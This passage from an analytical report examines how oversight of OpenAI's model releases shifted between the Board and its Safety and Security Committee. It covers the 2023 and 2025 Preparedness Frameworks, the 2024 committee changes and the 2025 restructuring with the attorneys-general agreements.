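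The directors could present a reversal as an ordinary use of a published procedure, or they could keep it quiet. If the Board asked for another month of tests and Altman agreed, he could announce the delay as his own decision without embarrassing anyone. The lack of a duty to publish reversals is bad for outsiders, but it may make directors more willing to act.

### Criticism and OpenAI's response

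Zvi viewed the 2023 framework favourably overall. He thought it exceeded expectations but depended on OpenAI "honoring its spirit". This is especially true of the reversal right, because a passive Board could comply fully with the framework without ever examining a decision. A Board that wanted to use the right could get around most of the gaps by asking for notice of every launch, agreeing a voting procedure in advance and telling the chief executive not to release any High model until the directors had met.

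OpenAI had in effect rejected Zvi's call for several vetoes when it denied the SAG any power to block by delay. Its later documents come closest to a reply on the Board's role. The 2025 framework lets the SSC see the process and review decisions, but the sentence on reversal still names the Board and keeps the same operative words, and OpenAI added no waiting period. The SSC's authority to halt a release it finds unsafe, as reported by Fortune (2025), is a more substantial response because it is much closer to a veto.

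In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin attributed the rewrite to the Hugging Face break-in and to a finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. Neither event was a dispute about the Board's powers, so OpenAI may well leave the sentence on reversing decisions unchanged. OpenAI could remove the worst of the timing problem, without giving directors a say in every launch, by requiring a short pause before the release of any High model and the Board's consent before it publishes a model's weights.

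## How a board committee took on safety reviews in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that directors could hold back a model before its launch, a power the framework had not given them. This power came with a change to the Board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and OpenAI did not add the power to the framework.

### The first committee

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led, less than a year after creating it, according to Cyprus Mail (2024). The team had worked on keeping AI systems to their intended objectives. Later that month, on 21 May, OpenAI still described the Board as the only body overseeing Leadership's safety decisions and promised more time for safety testing before major launches. The Board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a week later.

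When OpenAI announced the committee, it cited its next frontier model, which it had recently begun to train, and did not mention the departures. Taylor chaired the committee and led it with fellow directors D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director.

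Six of the committee's original nine members worked for OpenAI. One advantage was that directors could question Madry about his team's tests without going through Leadership, which the 2023 framework did not guarantee. But they would have to do so in front of Altman, his chief executive. Altman could already vote on whether to reverse his own decisions, and now he also helped write the committee's advice on safety.

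The committee could only make recommendations to the full Board. If the committee had thought a model unsafe in June 2024, the Board would still have had to use its reversal right, or its general authority over the company, to stop the release.

The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes and safeguards over 90 days. It was then to report to the full Board, and OpenAI would publish the recommendations that the Board adopted. The 90 days ended on 26 August and OpenAI published the results on 16 September, so the Board probably spent about three weeks considering the recommendations. OpenAI described the changes the committee wanted but disclosed very little about the problems the committee had found.

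### The independent committee

OpenAI adopted recommendations in five areas in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The first was independent governance, under which the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would become "an independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Zico Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as its other members. Time reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts left the committee.

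Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) had announced his appointment to the Board less than six weeks earlier, citing his work on AI safety and the reliability of machine learning systems. He could presumably tell from a test report which tests were missing, which few of the other directors could do.

The committee's independence meant independence from management. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* fairly called it "(almost)" independent, since all four members also sat on the Board with Altman. Firstpost's *Sam Altman steps down from OpenAI board's safety and security committee* (2024) reported concerns that the committee would hesitate to damage OpenAI's commercial ambitions. In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, had argued more broadly in the Economist that without outside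 oversight, self-regulation of this kind "will end up unenforceable".

Altman's departure from the committee solved the problem of a chief executive helping to lead the group that examines his decisions, but it did not resolve either of the broader objections.

It is not entirely clear when Altman left the committee. Firstpost reported that the committee reviewed o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, after he had stepped down. But on 16 September OpenAI wrote that the committee "will become" independent, and described the o1 review as already complete. Altman may have left before the announcement or kept out of that review, but OpenAI did not say either.

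Under the new arrangement, Leadership would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee would also deal regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, which kept it in some contact with the staff who had just left the committee. The committee and the Board would receive regular reports that also covered the monitoring of models after release, and the full Board would get periodic briefings. OpenAI did not say how often any of these reports or briefings would take place.

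### Who could delay a release

OpenAI wrote that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "will, along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The most natural reading is that the committee and the full Board both had this authority, because "along with the full board" applies to all of the oversight, including the power to delay.

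Most press coverage did not mention that the committee shared the power to delay launches with the Board. Fortune (2024) accurately reported that the committee would gain this power, where before it could only make recommendations, but left out the Board's share, so a reader would have concluded that the committee held the power alone.

It is less clear whether the committee could act without the Board. "Along with" could mean that either body may delay a release, or that they must do so together. The second reading would give the committee little more power than it had in May, since it would again need the Board's agreement to act.

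In September 2024, after Nakasone and Kolter had joined, the Board had nine members, so under Delaware's default rule a decision at a full meeting required five votes. The SSC had four members, one vote short of a majority. Three of them would be enough to delay a launch if the committee could act alone. Otherwise, even all four would need the support of one of the other five directors, who included Altman.

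Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, but ordinarily only if all the members are directors. The May committee included five employees, so it was poorly suited to do more than advise, while the September committee could exercise board powers. The Board's resolution or the committee's charter should give the exact terms, but OpenAI included neither in its announcement.

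OpenAI described the power again before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. It wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This time it did not mention the full Board.

The omission supports the view that the committee could act alone, because if OpenAI believed otherwise, it would be misleading governments about its safeguards. But it is weak evidence that the Board had lost its share of the power. The update covers the committee in two sentences and links to the September announcement, so OpenAI was probably summarising the arrangement, not changing it. The summary also mentions the committee's formation in May 2024 and then its power to delay, as if it had that power from the start, although the first committee could only advise.

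Kolter later described the committee's power in weaker terms, saying in *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a November 2025 Associated Press interview published by The Independent, that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Leadership could refuse a request, at least until the full Board backed it. But Kolter may have been politely describing a power that management would not dare to resist, and the article describes the committee as able to halt a release.

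These accounts suggest that OpenAI gave the power to both the committee and the full Board in September 2024, and meant the committee to be able to use it without a full Board vote. OpenAI's own words support the first point, but the second is an inference, and Kolter's remark is some evidence against it.

### Delay compared with reversal

| | Power to delay (September 2024) | Reversal right (2023 framework) |
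|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The SSC and the full Board | The full Board |
| When it can work | Before a launch | After Leadership decides, including after a launch |
| Who must move first | Leadership briefs the committee, which must then object | Leadership decides, and the Board must then overrule it |
| What it can achieve | Keeps a model from the public until safety concerns are met | Cancels or withdraws a release, or requires a different course |

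In the invented timetable in the previous section, Leadership approved the model on 12 April, four days before the launch. If Leadership had briefed the SSC on 8 April, the committee could have asked the testers to settle their doubts about the safeguards before Leadership made a decision that the board might have to reverse. The model would have stayed inside the company while the testers did so.

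OpenAI set no minimum period between a briefing and a release, so a briefing on the morning of the launch would have left the committee a few hours to act. heise online reported that the committee would have 90 days, but OpenAI announced no such period. The figure probably comes from the length of the committee's summer review.

A launch went ahead if the committee said nothing, as it would under a veto. But objecting was easier than reversing a decision, because a committee can ask for two more weeks of testing without telling the chief executive he was wrong.

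OpenAI did not say who would judge whether the concerns had been "addressed", and that determined how long a delay could last. The committee could hold a model back indefinitely if the judgment were its own, and the delay would amount to a ban. If Leadership judged, it could add a filter, declare the matter closed and launch the next day. The committee is the more sensible choice, since Leadership could otherwise end any delay at will.

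The SSC's power to delay a release, like a veto, ended once the model launched. OpenAI had tied the power to releases, so it did not cover training or use within the company. If a model reached Critical during training and Leadership carried on, the SSC would have no launch to delay, and the Board would have to rely on its right to mandate a different course.

The SSC's power to delay a release was in one respect broader than the reversal right. The reversal right belongs to a framework that covers only catastrophic risk, whereas OpenAI said the SSC could delay a release over "safety concerns" and set no threshold for them. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's work was not only about existential dangers but also about chatbots' effects on people's mental health. By that account, the SSC could hold back a chatbot likely to harm vulnerable users even if the model scored Low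 in every category of the framework.

### Seven months with two sets of rules

From September 2024 until April 2025, two documents together described how OpenAI supervised a release. The 2023 framework remained in force and named only the Board, while the September announcement set out the SSC's powers. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI still linked to the 2023 text as its current framework and said it would publish a revision later that year.

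The two documents did not openly contradict each other, since the committee could delay a launch beforehand and the Board could still reverse the decision afterwards. But OpenAI never explained how the two powers were meant to work together, and several practical questions had no public answer.

Under the framework, the monthly reports and the Safety Advisory Group's cases went to all nine directors on the Board. After September, the five directors outside the committee could reasonably assume that Kolter's group was studying the details. Large boards normally divide work this way, and it probably improved the review. It may also have made the Board less likely to use its right to reverse decisions, because a director who has left the evidence to four colleagues has little basis for overruling a launch that they accepted.

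OpenAI also did not say what would happen if the SSC and the full Board disagreed, for example if Altman appealed to the Board after the SSC delayed a model. The Board had created the committee and could presumably override it or change its members. The framework did not address this, because OpenAI wrote it before the committee existed and its sentence on reversals concerns Leadership's decisions.

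It was also unclear who had to approve changes to the framework. In 2023 OpenAI had left such changes to Leadership, whose decisions the Board could reverse. In September 2024 it promised an "integrated safety and security framework" with clear criteria for launches, and said that the SSC would approve it. The committee would have to approve this framework in advance, a power it did not have over any individual model. But OpenAI did not say whether the integrated framework would replace the Preparedness Framework or sit above it. When it announced a revised Preparedness Framework in its February update, it did not mention the committee's approval.

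OpenAI continued to release products, including the full version of o1 and the video generator Sora in December, and Operator, which carries out tasks on websites, in January. It had promised the SSC briefings on "major model releases" but had not defined "major". The full o1 surely qualified. Whether Operator did is less clear, because much of the risk came from letting a model act on the web, and Leadership could have treated it as a new product built on existing technology. Under the 2023 framework, the directors were at least supposed to receive the monthly report, however the company classified the release.

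The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was the first to name the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as the body overseeing Leadership's decisions.

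## What the April 2025 framework changed and what it kept

The 2023 framework mentions the Board in about fifteen sentences, while the 2025 framework mentions the Board or its committee, the SSC, in three. The introduction states that the SSC "provides oversight" of Leadership's decisions. In Appendix B, on decision-making, one sentence gives the SSC powers of review and another repeats the Board's right to reverse decisions.

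Most of the revision concerned risks and safeguards. OpenAI now tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of the model autonomy category. It removed persuasion from the framework and made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for research. It kept the High and Critical levels but dropped Low and Medium, which it said had played no operational role. Both remaining levels now describe what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI kept the economic threshold for the harm it wants to prevent, but replaced the 2023 reference to "many individuals" with a threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured. A threat to several hundred people might have counted in 2023 but would not now.

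### The two texts side by side

| Subject | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a decision or ordering a different course | The Board, "where necessary" | The Board, in the same words |
| Seeing processes, reviewing decisions, requiring reports | The Board | The SSC |
| Final decisions | Leadership, as "default decision-maker", with the Board able to overrule | Leadership, which also accepts remaining risks and decides whether to release |
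| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, Leadership and the Board | No monthly report; reports on each covered deployment go to the SAG |
| Documents sent without a request | Promised to the Board | No such promise |
| The SAG's cases | The chair shares them with the Board | The SAG sends its recommendations and reasons to Leadership |
| Appointments to the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the Board | Leadership |
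| Outside checks | Audits on a schedule set by the SAG, or at the request of Leadership or the Board | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testers are available |
| Standard for release | A score of Medium or below after mitigation | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Careless rivals | No rule | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
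| Changes to the framework | The SAG advises, Leadership decides, the Board can overrule | The same standard process |

OpenAI also kept the rules that had left the Board dependent on management. Leadership can still decide without the SAG, the fast track for emergencies still does not mention the Board, and OpenAI can still launch immediately after a decision.

### Who may reverse a decision

The 2023 framework let the Board review decisions and require reports from Leadership. The April 2025 framework gave these powers to the Board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but kept the wording "as necessary to fulfill the Board's oversight role". It also kept the sentence saying that the Board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", changing only "BoD" to "Board".

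The most literal reading is that the committee can review decisions but only the full Board can reverse them. OpenAI had just defined "Board" as the OpenAI Board of Directors, and it mentioned the committee only in the sentence about reviewing decisions. This reading also fits the committee's original purpose, since OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full Board. If this reading is right, Kolter's committee could conclude that a model already on sale was dangerous but would still need a majority of the Board, on which Altman sits, to withdraw it.

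It is also possible that the SSC acts for the Board, so that its reversals count as the Board's. The SSC's review supports the Board's oversight, which suggests that OpenAI saw the SSC as doing the Board's work. Delaware law allows a board to delegate power in this way, and in February 2025 OpenAI described the SSC's power to delay a release without mentioning the full Board. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) listed the reversal sentence among the provisions for the SSC, so they may have understood it this way, though they did not argue the point.

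The literal reading fits the words better, but the framework does not show what the Board has delegated. A committee has whatever powers its board gives it, normally in a resolution or charter, and the framework neither includes nor cites one. Such a document would show whether the SSC may reverse a decision or only recommend a reversal, how many members must agree, and whether they must consult the full Board first. Even if the Board has delegated the right to reverse decisions, it would ordinarily keep the power to do so itself.

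The uncertainty matters most for a model that is already public or still in training, because the SSC's power to delay a release does not cover those cases. If only the full Board can reverse a decision about such a model, it would have to act without a stated right to the information that the SSC's four directors are entitled to see.

### What the Board no longer receives by right

The largest loss is the monthly report, which was to come straight from the people who ran the tests, whether or not a launch was planned. OpenAI replaced it with two documents for the SAG. A Capabilities Report gives a model's test results. A Safeguards Report covers the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. A director who read both would probably understand a launch better than one who read a monthly summary, but OpenAI did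 not promise a copy to the Board or the SSC.

OpenAI also requires these reports only for deployments that the framework covers, and the SAG decides doubtful cases. Whether a report is required can therefore depend on how the company classifies a model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a public safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The 2023 rules required the testers to report to the directors every month, however the company classified its products.

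OpenAI also dropped its promise to send the Board appropriate documents without being asked, and the SAG chair's duty to share each case with the directors. The SSC can require any report it wants, but it has to know there is something to ask for. In the invented timetable from spring 2024, the directors had both the monthly report and the SAG's case before the launch, but the 2025 text does not require either document to reach a director.

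The Board never had much say in choosing the SAG, but losing that say matters more because the SAG has a new role. In 2023 the Board was to oversee how Leadership implemented the framework. In 2025 OpenAI made the SAG and the head of the safety organization responsible for overseeing the framework's "design, implementation, and adherence". Leadership now appoints the group that checks whether the company follows the framework, and does not have to consult anyone about the appointments.

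The directors lost the right to request an audit, but that right may have been worth little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had ignored its 2023 commitment to independent audits. He called the new wording "weaker but more honest".

These omissions do not prove that any practice ended. The 2025 framework does not withdraw the regular reports and briefings that OpenAI promised the SSC and the Board in September 2024. OpenAI has since written in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, so it does not treat the Preparedness Framework as a complete account. OpenAI can also send its directors more than its public policy requires, so the testers may still write to them every month.

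The April 2025 framework certainly changed the standard to which outsiders can hold OpenAI. In March 2025, a journalist could have asked whether the Board had received that month's report, and OpenAI would have had to explain if it had not. By May, the rules no longer included a monthly report, so a journalist could not hold the company to that requirement.

The SSC did gain from the new wording. The 2023 framework allowed redactions in the reports and decisions visible to the Board. In the 2025 version, the limit on access to highly sensitive information applies only to employees, who may request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation. Nothing in the text lets Leadership redact a report that the SSC has required.

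### Leadership accepts the remaining risk

Under Appendix B, Leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". The express power to accept residual risk, the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, is new. OpenAI had already called Leadership's decisions final in 2023, though a decision that the Board may reverse is not strictly final.

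Under the 2023 framework, a chief executive who released a model that still scored High after mitigation would have broken a rule. The 2025 framework still requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, but a chief executive who releases a model with some danger remaining may be doing what Appendix B assigns to Leadership. A director who objects will usually have to argue that the chief executive accepted too much risk, which is harder than arguing that he ignored a score.

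The change has some merit. Whenever a company releases a powerful model, someone accepts the remaining risk, but the 2023 text obscured this by relying on a score. A director can now ask who accepted the risk and on what evidence.

The SAG's advice may give an objecting director little support. The SAG can recommend a release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or different deployment conditions. The April 2025 framework no longer includes the 2023 reminder that a pause in development or deployment might be necessary as a last resort.

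### What a reviewer could call a breach

Suppose expert testers try 100 times to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a High model, and the safeguards stop 97 attempts. The SAG considers this sufficient, and the chief executive agrees. A director might think three failures are far too many, but could not cite a numerical standard in the framework that the company had failed to meet.

Stein-Perlman made this criticism in general terms, calling the High standard "super vague" because OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI, however, claimed in its announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it had introduced "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means. The revision did add a long appendix of possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warned that these examples were not a definitive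 checklist, so a director could not treat a missing safeguard as a breach.

The old score was clearer, but it may have measured the wrong thing. In its change log, OpenAI called it "flawed" to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. Stein-Perlman agreed, explaining that safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but users can find ways around them. Under the 2023 text, testers had to look for the worst case they knew of, which should have caught some of these failures. But a model could still have scored Medium and satisfied the rule while being dangerous. Examining each safeguard separately is probably a better test of whether a model is safe, though it makes it harder to show that the company broke its rules.

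Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models rated High, whereas its previous limit was Medium. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's rating with its safeguards in place.

Some of the 2025 rules are specific enough for a director to enforce. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For major deployments, it must publish the test results and its reasons for the release, subject to redactions. Employees may report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate them and correct any it confirms. Such reports would be useful to directors who otherwise rely on management, but OpenAI did not say it would pass them on to the Board or the SSC.

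### The clause on rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguard requirements for a kind of capability if a rival releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

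Directors could easily check whether the company had made a public acknowledgement, but the rest would be harder to check. To compare OpenAI's safeguards with a rival's, they would need to know how the rival's work, which the rival may not have disclosed.

Rivals' conduct can also affect a decision without this clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. If dangerous models are already available elsewhere, the SAG could conclude that a new OpenAI model adds little risk and recommend weaker safeguards in an ordinary review. OpenAI may not have intended this, but as written, the framework requires a public acknowledgement only when the company uses the separate clause on rivals. A director would have to ask how much weight the SAG had given to other companies' models.

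Much of the press criticism was about this clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

Two writers who had studied the whole document viewed the clause more favorably. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi thought it created good incentives, because a reckless company would lose some of its advantage and OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its own standards. He also wanted OpenAI to name the rival, and suggested that a trusted third party check the comparison. Stein-Perlman did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors, but he also approved of the clause and thought it might make it easier for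 the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

### Does the framework bind anyone?

Coggins and colleagues examined how far the 2025 framework obliges anyone at OpenAI to act. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object makes some actions possible or easy for particular people. They graded passages about Leadership, the SAG and the SSC by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action, and only demands and refusals leave no way around them.

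The study concluded that OpenAI requests safety measures but does not demand any, and that the chief executive may reject all of the SAG's advice. It classified the committee's powers of review as a request for oversight, and the right to reverse decisions as a request to intervene when required. It also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. OpenAI prioritized testing for some of the risks in three of the catalogue's 24 categories, although the study acknowledged that the company tests for other dangers outside the framework.

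The grading suits the reversal right, because "may" does not oblige the Board to do anything. The study's broader conclusion is less persuasive. It finds no demands partly because the framework is only a PDF file. Every voluntary policy would fail that test, including the 2023 framework with its monthly report, so the test cannot show whether the revision weakened the Board. The study also applies the test inconsistently, since it graded the rule against filibusters as a refusal, which implies that a PDF can bind the SAG.

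The study also wrongly states, citing the May 2024 announcement, that Altman co-leads the SSC, and it argues that his role compromises the committee's independence. Altman had left the committee before the study appeared, as Fortune reported in September 2024. Correcting the error removes one of the study's reasons for doubting the committee but does not affect the study's grading of the clauses.

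Zvi called the framework a "trust us" document but credited OpenAI with not pretending to make firm commitments. He accepted that the Board could technically reverse Altman's decisions, then pointed out that it could also fire him, and "We all know how that turned out". Stein-Perlman did not expect the SAG, the SSC or the Board to successfully object to a decision.

These are predictions about how people will behave, and no wording in the framework could refute them. The events of November 2023 are some evidence for them, but the directors were removing the chief executive, which is a much bigger step than holding back one model.

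Neither writer discussed the reports that the Board had lost, nor did Goldman and Kahn. The change log would not have helped them notice the loss. Its entry on governance begins "Clarify the governance process", even though the revision removed five of the Board's rights from the text. The entry describes the SAG's duties and its advice to Leadership but does not mention the Board, the SSC or the monthly report. Zvi warned his readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

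OpenAI said it revised the framework mainly because its models were improving. It expected them to become capable of severe harm soon, and the necessary safeguards would take planning across the company. It was also releasing improved models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower, deeper studies to check those tests. OpenAI also said that it and other companies had learned a good deal from a year of working with such frameworks.

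The faster pace may explain the end of the monthly report. If a company releases models every few weeks, a report on each launch is more useful than a monthly survey, and a committee of four can probably deal with it sooner than a full board. But OpenAI did not give this explanation, and it would not explain why the company didn't promise directors a copy of the new reports, which would have taken very little effort.

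### The Board's part in approving the new text

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI had to show the Board any change to the framework, as with other cases, and the Board could reverse it. If OpenAI followed these rules, the directors received the draft that ended their right to a monthly report and had a chance to object.

OpenAI has not said whether this happened. In its April announcement, it thanked its internal teams, outside researchers and industry peers for their help with the new version but did not mention the Board or the SSC. The framework does not record a vote by either body.

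The committee had reason to expect a vote, because OpenAI had promised in 2024 that the committee would approve the "integrated safety and security framework". The 2025 framework could be that document, but OpenAI did not call it that and presented it as one part of a wider set of safety measures. If the integrated framework is a different document, the promise does not cover the 2025 text.

The Board may well have been content with the revision. It had created the SSC and accepted the plan for its oversight seven months earlier, so adding the committee to the framework was natural. That does not explain why the revision dropped the monthly report, which OpenAI could have redirected to the committee. Perhaps the directors believed the SSC already saw everything it needed. They may also have given the draft little attention, since under the 2023 rules it would take effect unless they objected.

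OpenAI kept this procedure for future changes. The Board can still reverse a revision, so Zvi went slightly too far when he wrote that Leadership could revise the framework however it wanted. The Board may soon have a revision to consider, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If Leadership left out the sentence that lets the Board reverse decisions, the Board would have to overrule Leadership to put it back.

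## Who holds the right since the October 2025 restructuring

The Board that may reverse Leadership's decisions is almost certainly the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit. OpenAI had less reason to specify this when it wrote the 2025 framework, before it converted its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025. The new company is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and it has its own board. The framework still refers to the "OpenAI Board of Directors" as if there were only one.

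### Two boards with nearly the same members

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework describes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the Board, and the SSC stayed with the nonprofit after the restructuring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 calls the SSC a committee of the Foundation's board. The same document gives the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of the most serious risks for European purposes, but does not mention a right to reverse decisions.

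OpenAI does not appear to have transferred the framework's written right of reversal to the company's board. There is a case that the board holds it anyway, because the chief executive runs the company and, under Delaware law, a corporation's directors ordinarily have authority over its business. But the directors have that authority with or without the framework.

The Foundation now controls the company as a shareholder and does not manage it directly. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares. If the Foundation's board reversed a decision to release a model and the executives refused to comply, its surest remedy would be to replace the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. In 2023 the written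 right arguably added little to the Board's general authority, but it probably matters more now that there is a second board between the Foundation and the chief executive.

In practice the two boards are largely the same people. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by critics of the restructuring from two advocacy groups, noted in early September that Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards. Directors who wanted to withdraw a model could vote to do so at the Foundation and, if management resisted, meet again as the company's board and order the withdrawal. But directors who accepted a launch as the company's board are unlikely to overrule it at the Foundation.

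The company's certificate of incorporation is supposed to limit the resulting conflict of interest. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This also applies when they respond to SSC decisions, so they could not properly oppose halting a release on the grounds that it would cost money. However, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue. Management could therefore present a decision to launch a month early as a commercial one.

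### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan for about a year and agreed not to object once OpenAI accepted their conditions. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, called it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company, and said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee.

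Delaware and California both required the SSC to remain a committee of the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require "mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The California memorandum contains the same words, and both documents apply the power even if a model meets the risk thresholds for release.

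OpenAI's 2024 announcement left open whether the committee could act without the full Board. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to require mitigations, with no mention of a Board vote. This is much stronger evidence that the committee can act alone than OpenAI's own descriptions. The memorandum also identifies the document that should settle the matter, a unanimous written consent of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. Altman was then a director, so he must have agreed to it. OpenAI has not published the consent, though Not For Private Gain has asked it to.

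California also obtained something closer to prior approval. The Foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the company may not proceed until the committee agrees or, on a weaker reading, that the committee in effect approves whatever it chooses not to halt.

The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, which could support either reading. Kolter's remark about requesting delays supports the weaker one. In the same interview, published by The Independent, he said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But the committee may have been approving launches for a year without OpenAI saying so. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general but has not made it public. Delaware's announcement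 does not mention the approval right, although Not For Private Gain attributes the right to Delaware's full statement as well.

### Kolter's seat in the room

Both states also required the SSC's chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair, initially Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He must receive all the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security.

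This partly makes up for the documents that OpenAI stopped promising the Board in April 2025. If management sends the company's directors a paper on a dangerous model, Kolter gets it without having to know that it exists. But if management tells the directors nothing about a worrying test, he receives nothing either, and the SSC must rely on its power to require reports from Leadership. He also has no vote at the company, so he would have to take any objection back to the SSC or the Foundation's board.

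### The reversal right and the committee's power compared

| | Reversal right | SSC's power to require mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The 2025 framework, a company policy | Agreements with two attorneys general, and a contract between the Foundation and the company |
| Holder | The Foundation's board | The SSC |
| Scope | Leadership's decisions under the framework, before or after launch | Safety and security in developing and deploying models, including models below the framework's thresholds |
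| What it can achieve | Reverses a decision or sets a different course | Requires safeguards, up to halting a release |
| Who can enforce it | The Foundation's board, through its control of the company's directors | The SSC under the contract, and the attorneys general |
| Who can change it | Leadership, on the SAG's advice, unless the Board reverses the change | The Foundation's board, with advance notice to California and limits set by the memorandum |

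The committee's power is stronger than the full Board's in most respects, mainly because someone outside OpenAI can enforce it. If the company ignored the committee's order to halt a release, California could take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If the company ignored a reversal by the full Board, the attorney general would need another basis for acting, such as the directors' legal duties to the nonprofit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, so it is evidently willing to go to court.

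The Preparedness Framework may be indirectly enforceable. California can penalize OpenAI for breaching its Frontier Governance Framework, which refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployments. A lawyer could argue that the state can therefore enforce Appendix B too. The argument looks weak, because OpenAI offered the reference only as "additional detail", and because Appendix B says only that the Board "may" reverse a decision, so the Board does not breach it by leaving a decision alone.

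It is less certain how far OpenAI could weaken the SSC. The Foundation must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies they are possible. The memorandum sets no notice period for these changes, although it requires at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. But OpenAI agreed that the committee would keep its power to halt releases, and neither party can end the memorandum alone. The Foundation could probably adjust the committee's other powers after giving notice, but removing its power to halt releases would breach the agreement.

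A stock market listing could test these protections. Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI planned one for 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive it. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Foundation's special shares, and with them its control over the company's directors.

The Board's reversal right still covers some decisions that the SSC's power may not. For example, an order to release a model that the chief executive had held back would hardly count as a mitigation. The SSC might be able to withdraw a model that is already public, since withdrawal is one way to mitigate a risk, but the agreements mention only "halting the release". If management argued that it was too late to halt the release of a model that had been on sale for six months, the full Board could avoid that dispute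 by reversing the decision to release it.

### The staff who inform the directors

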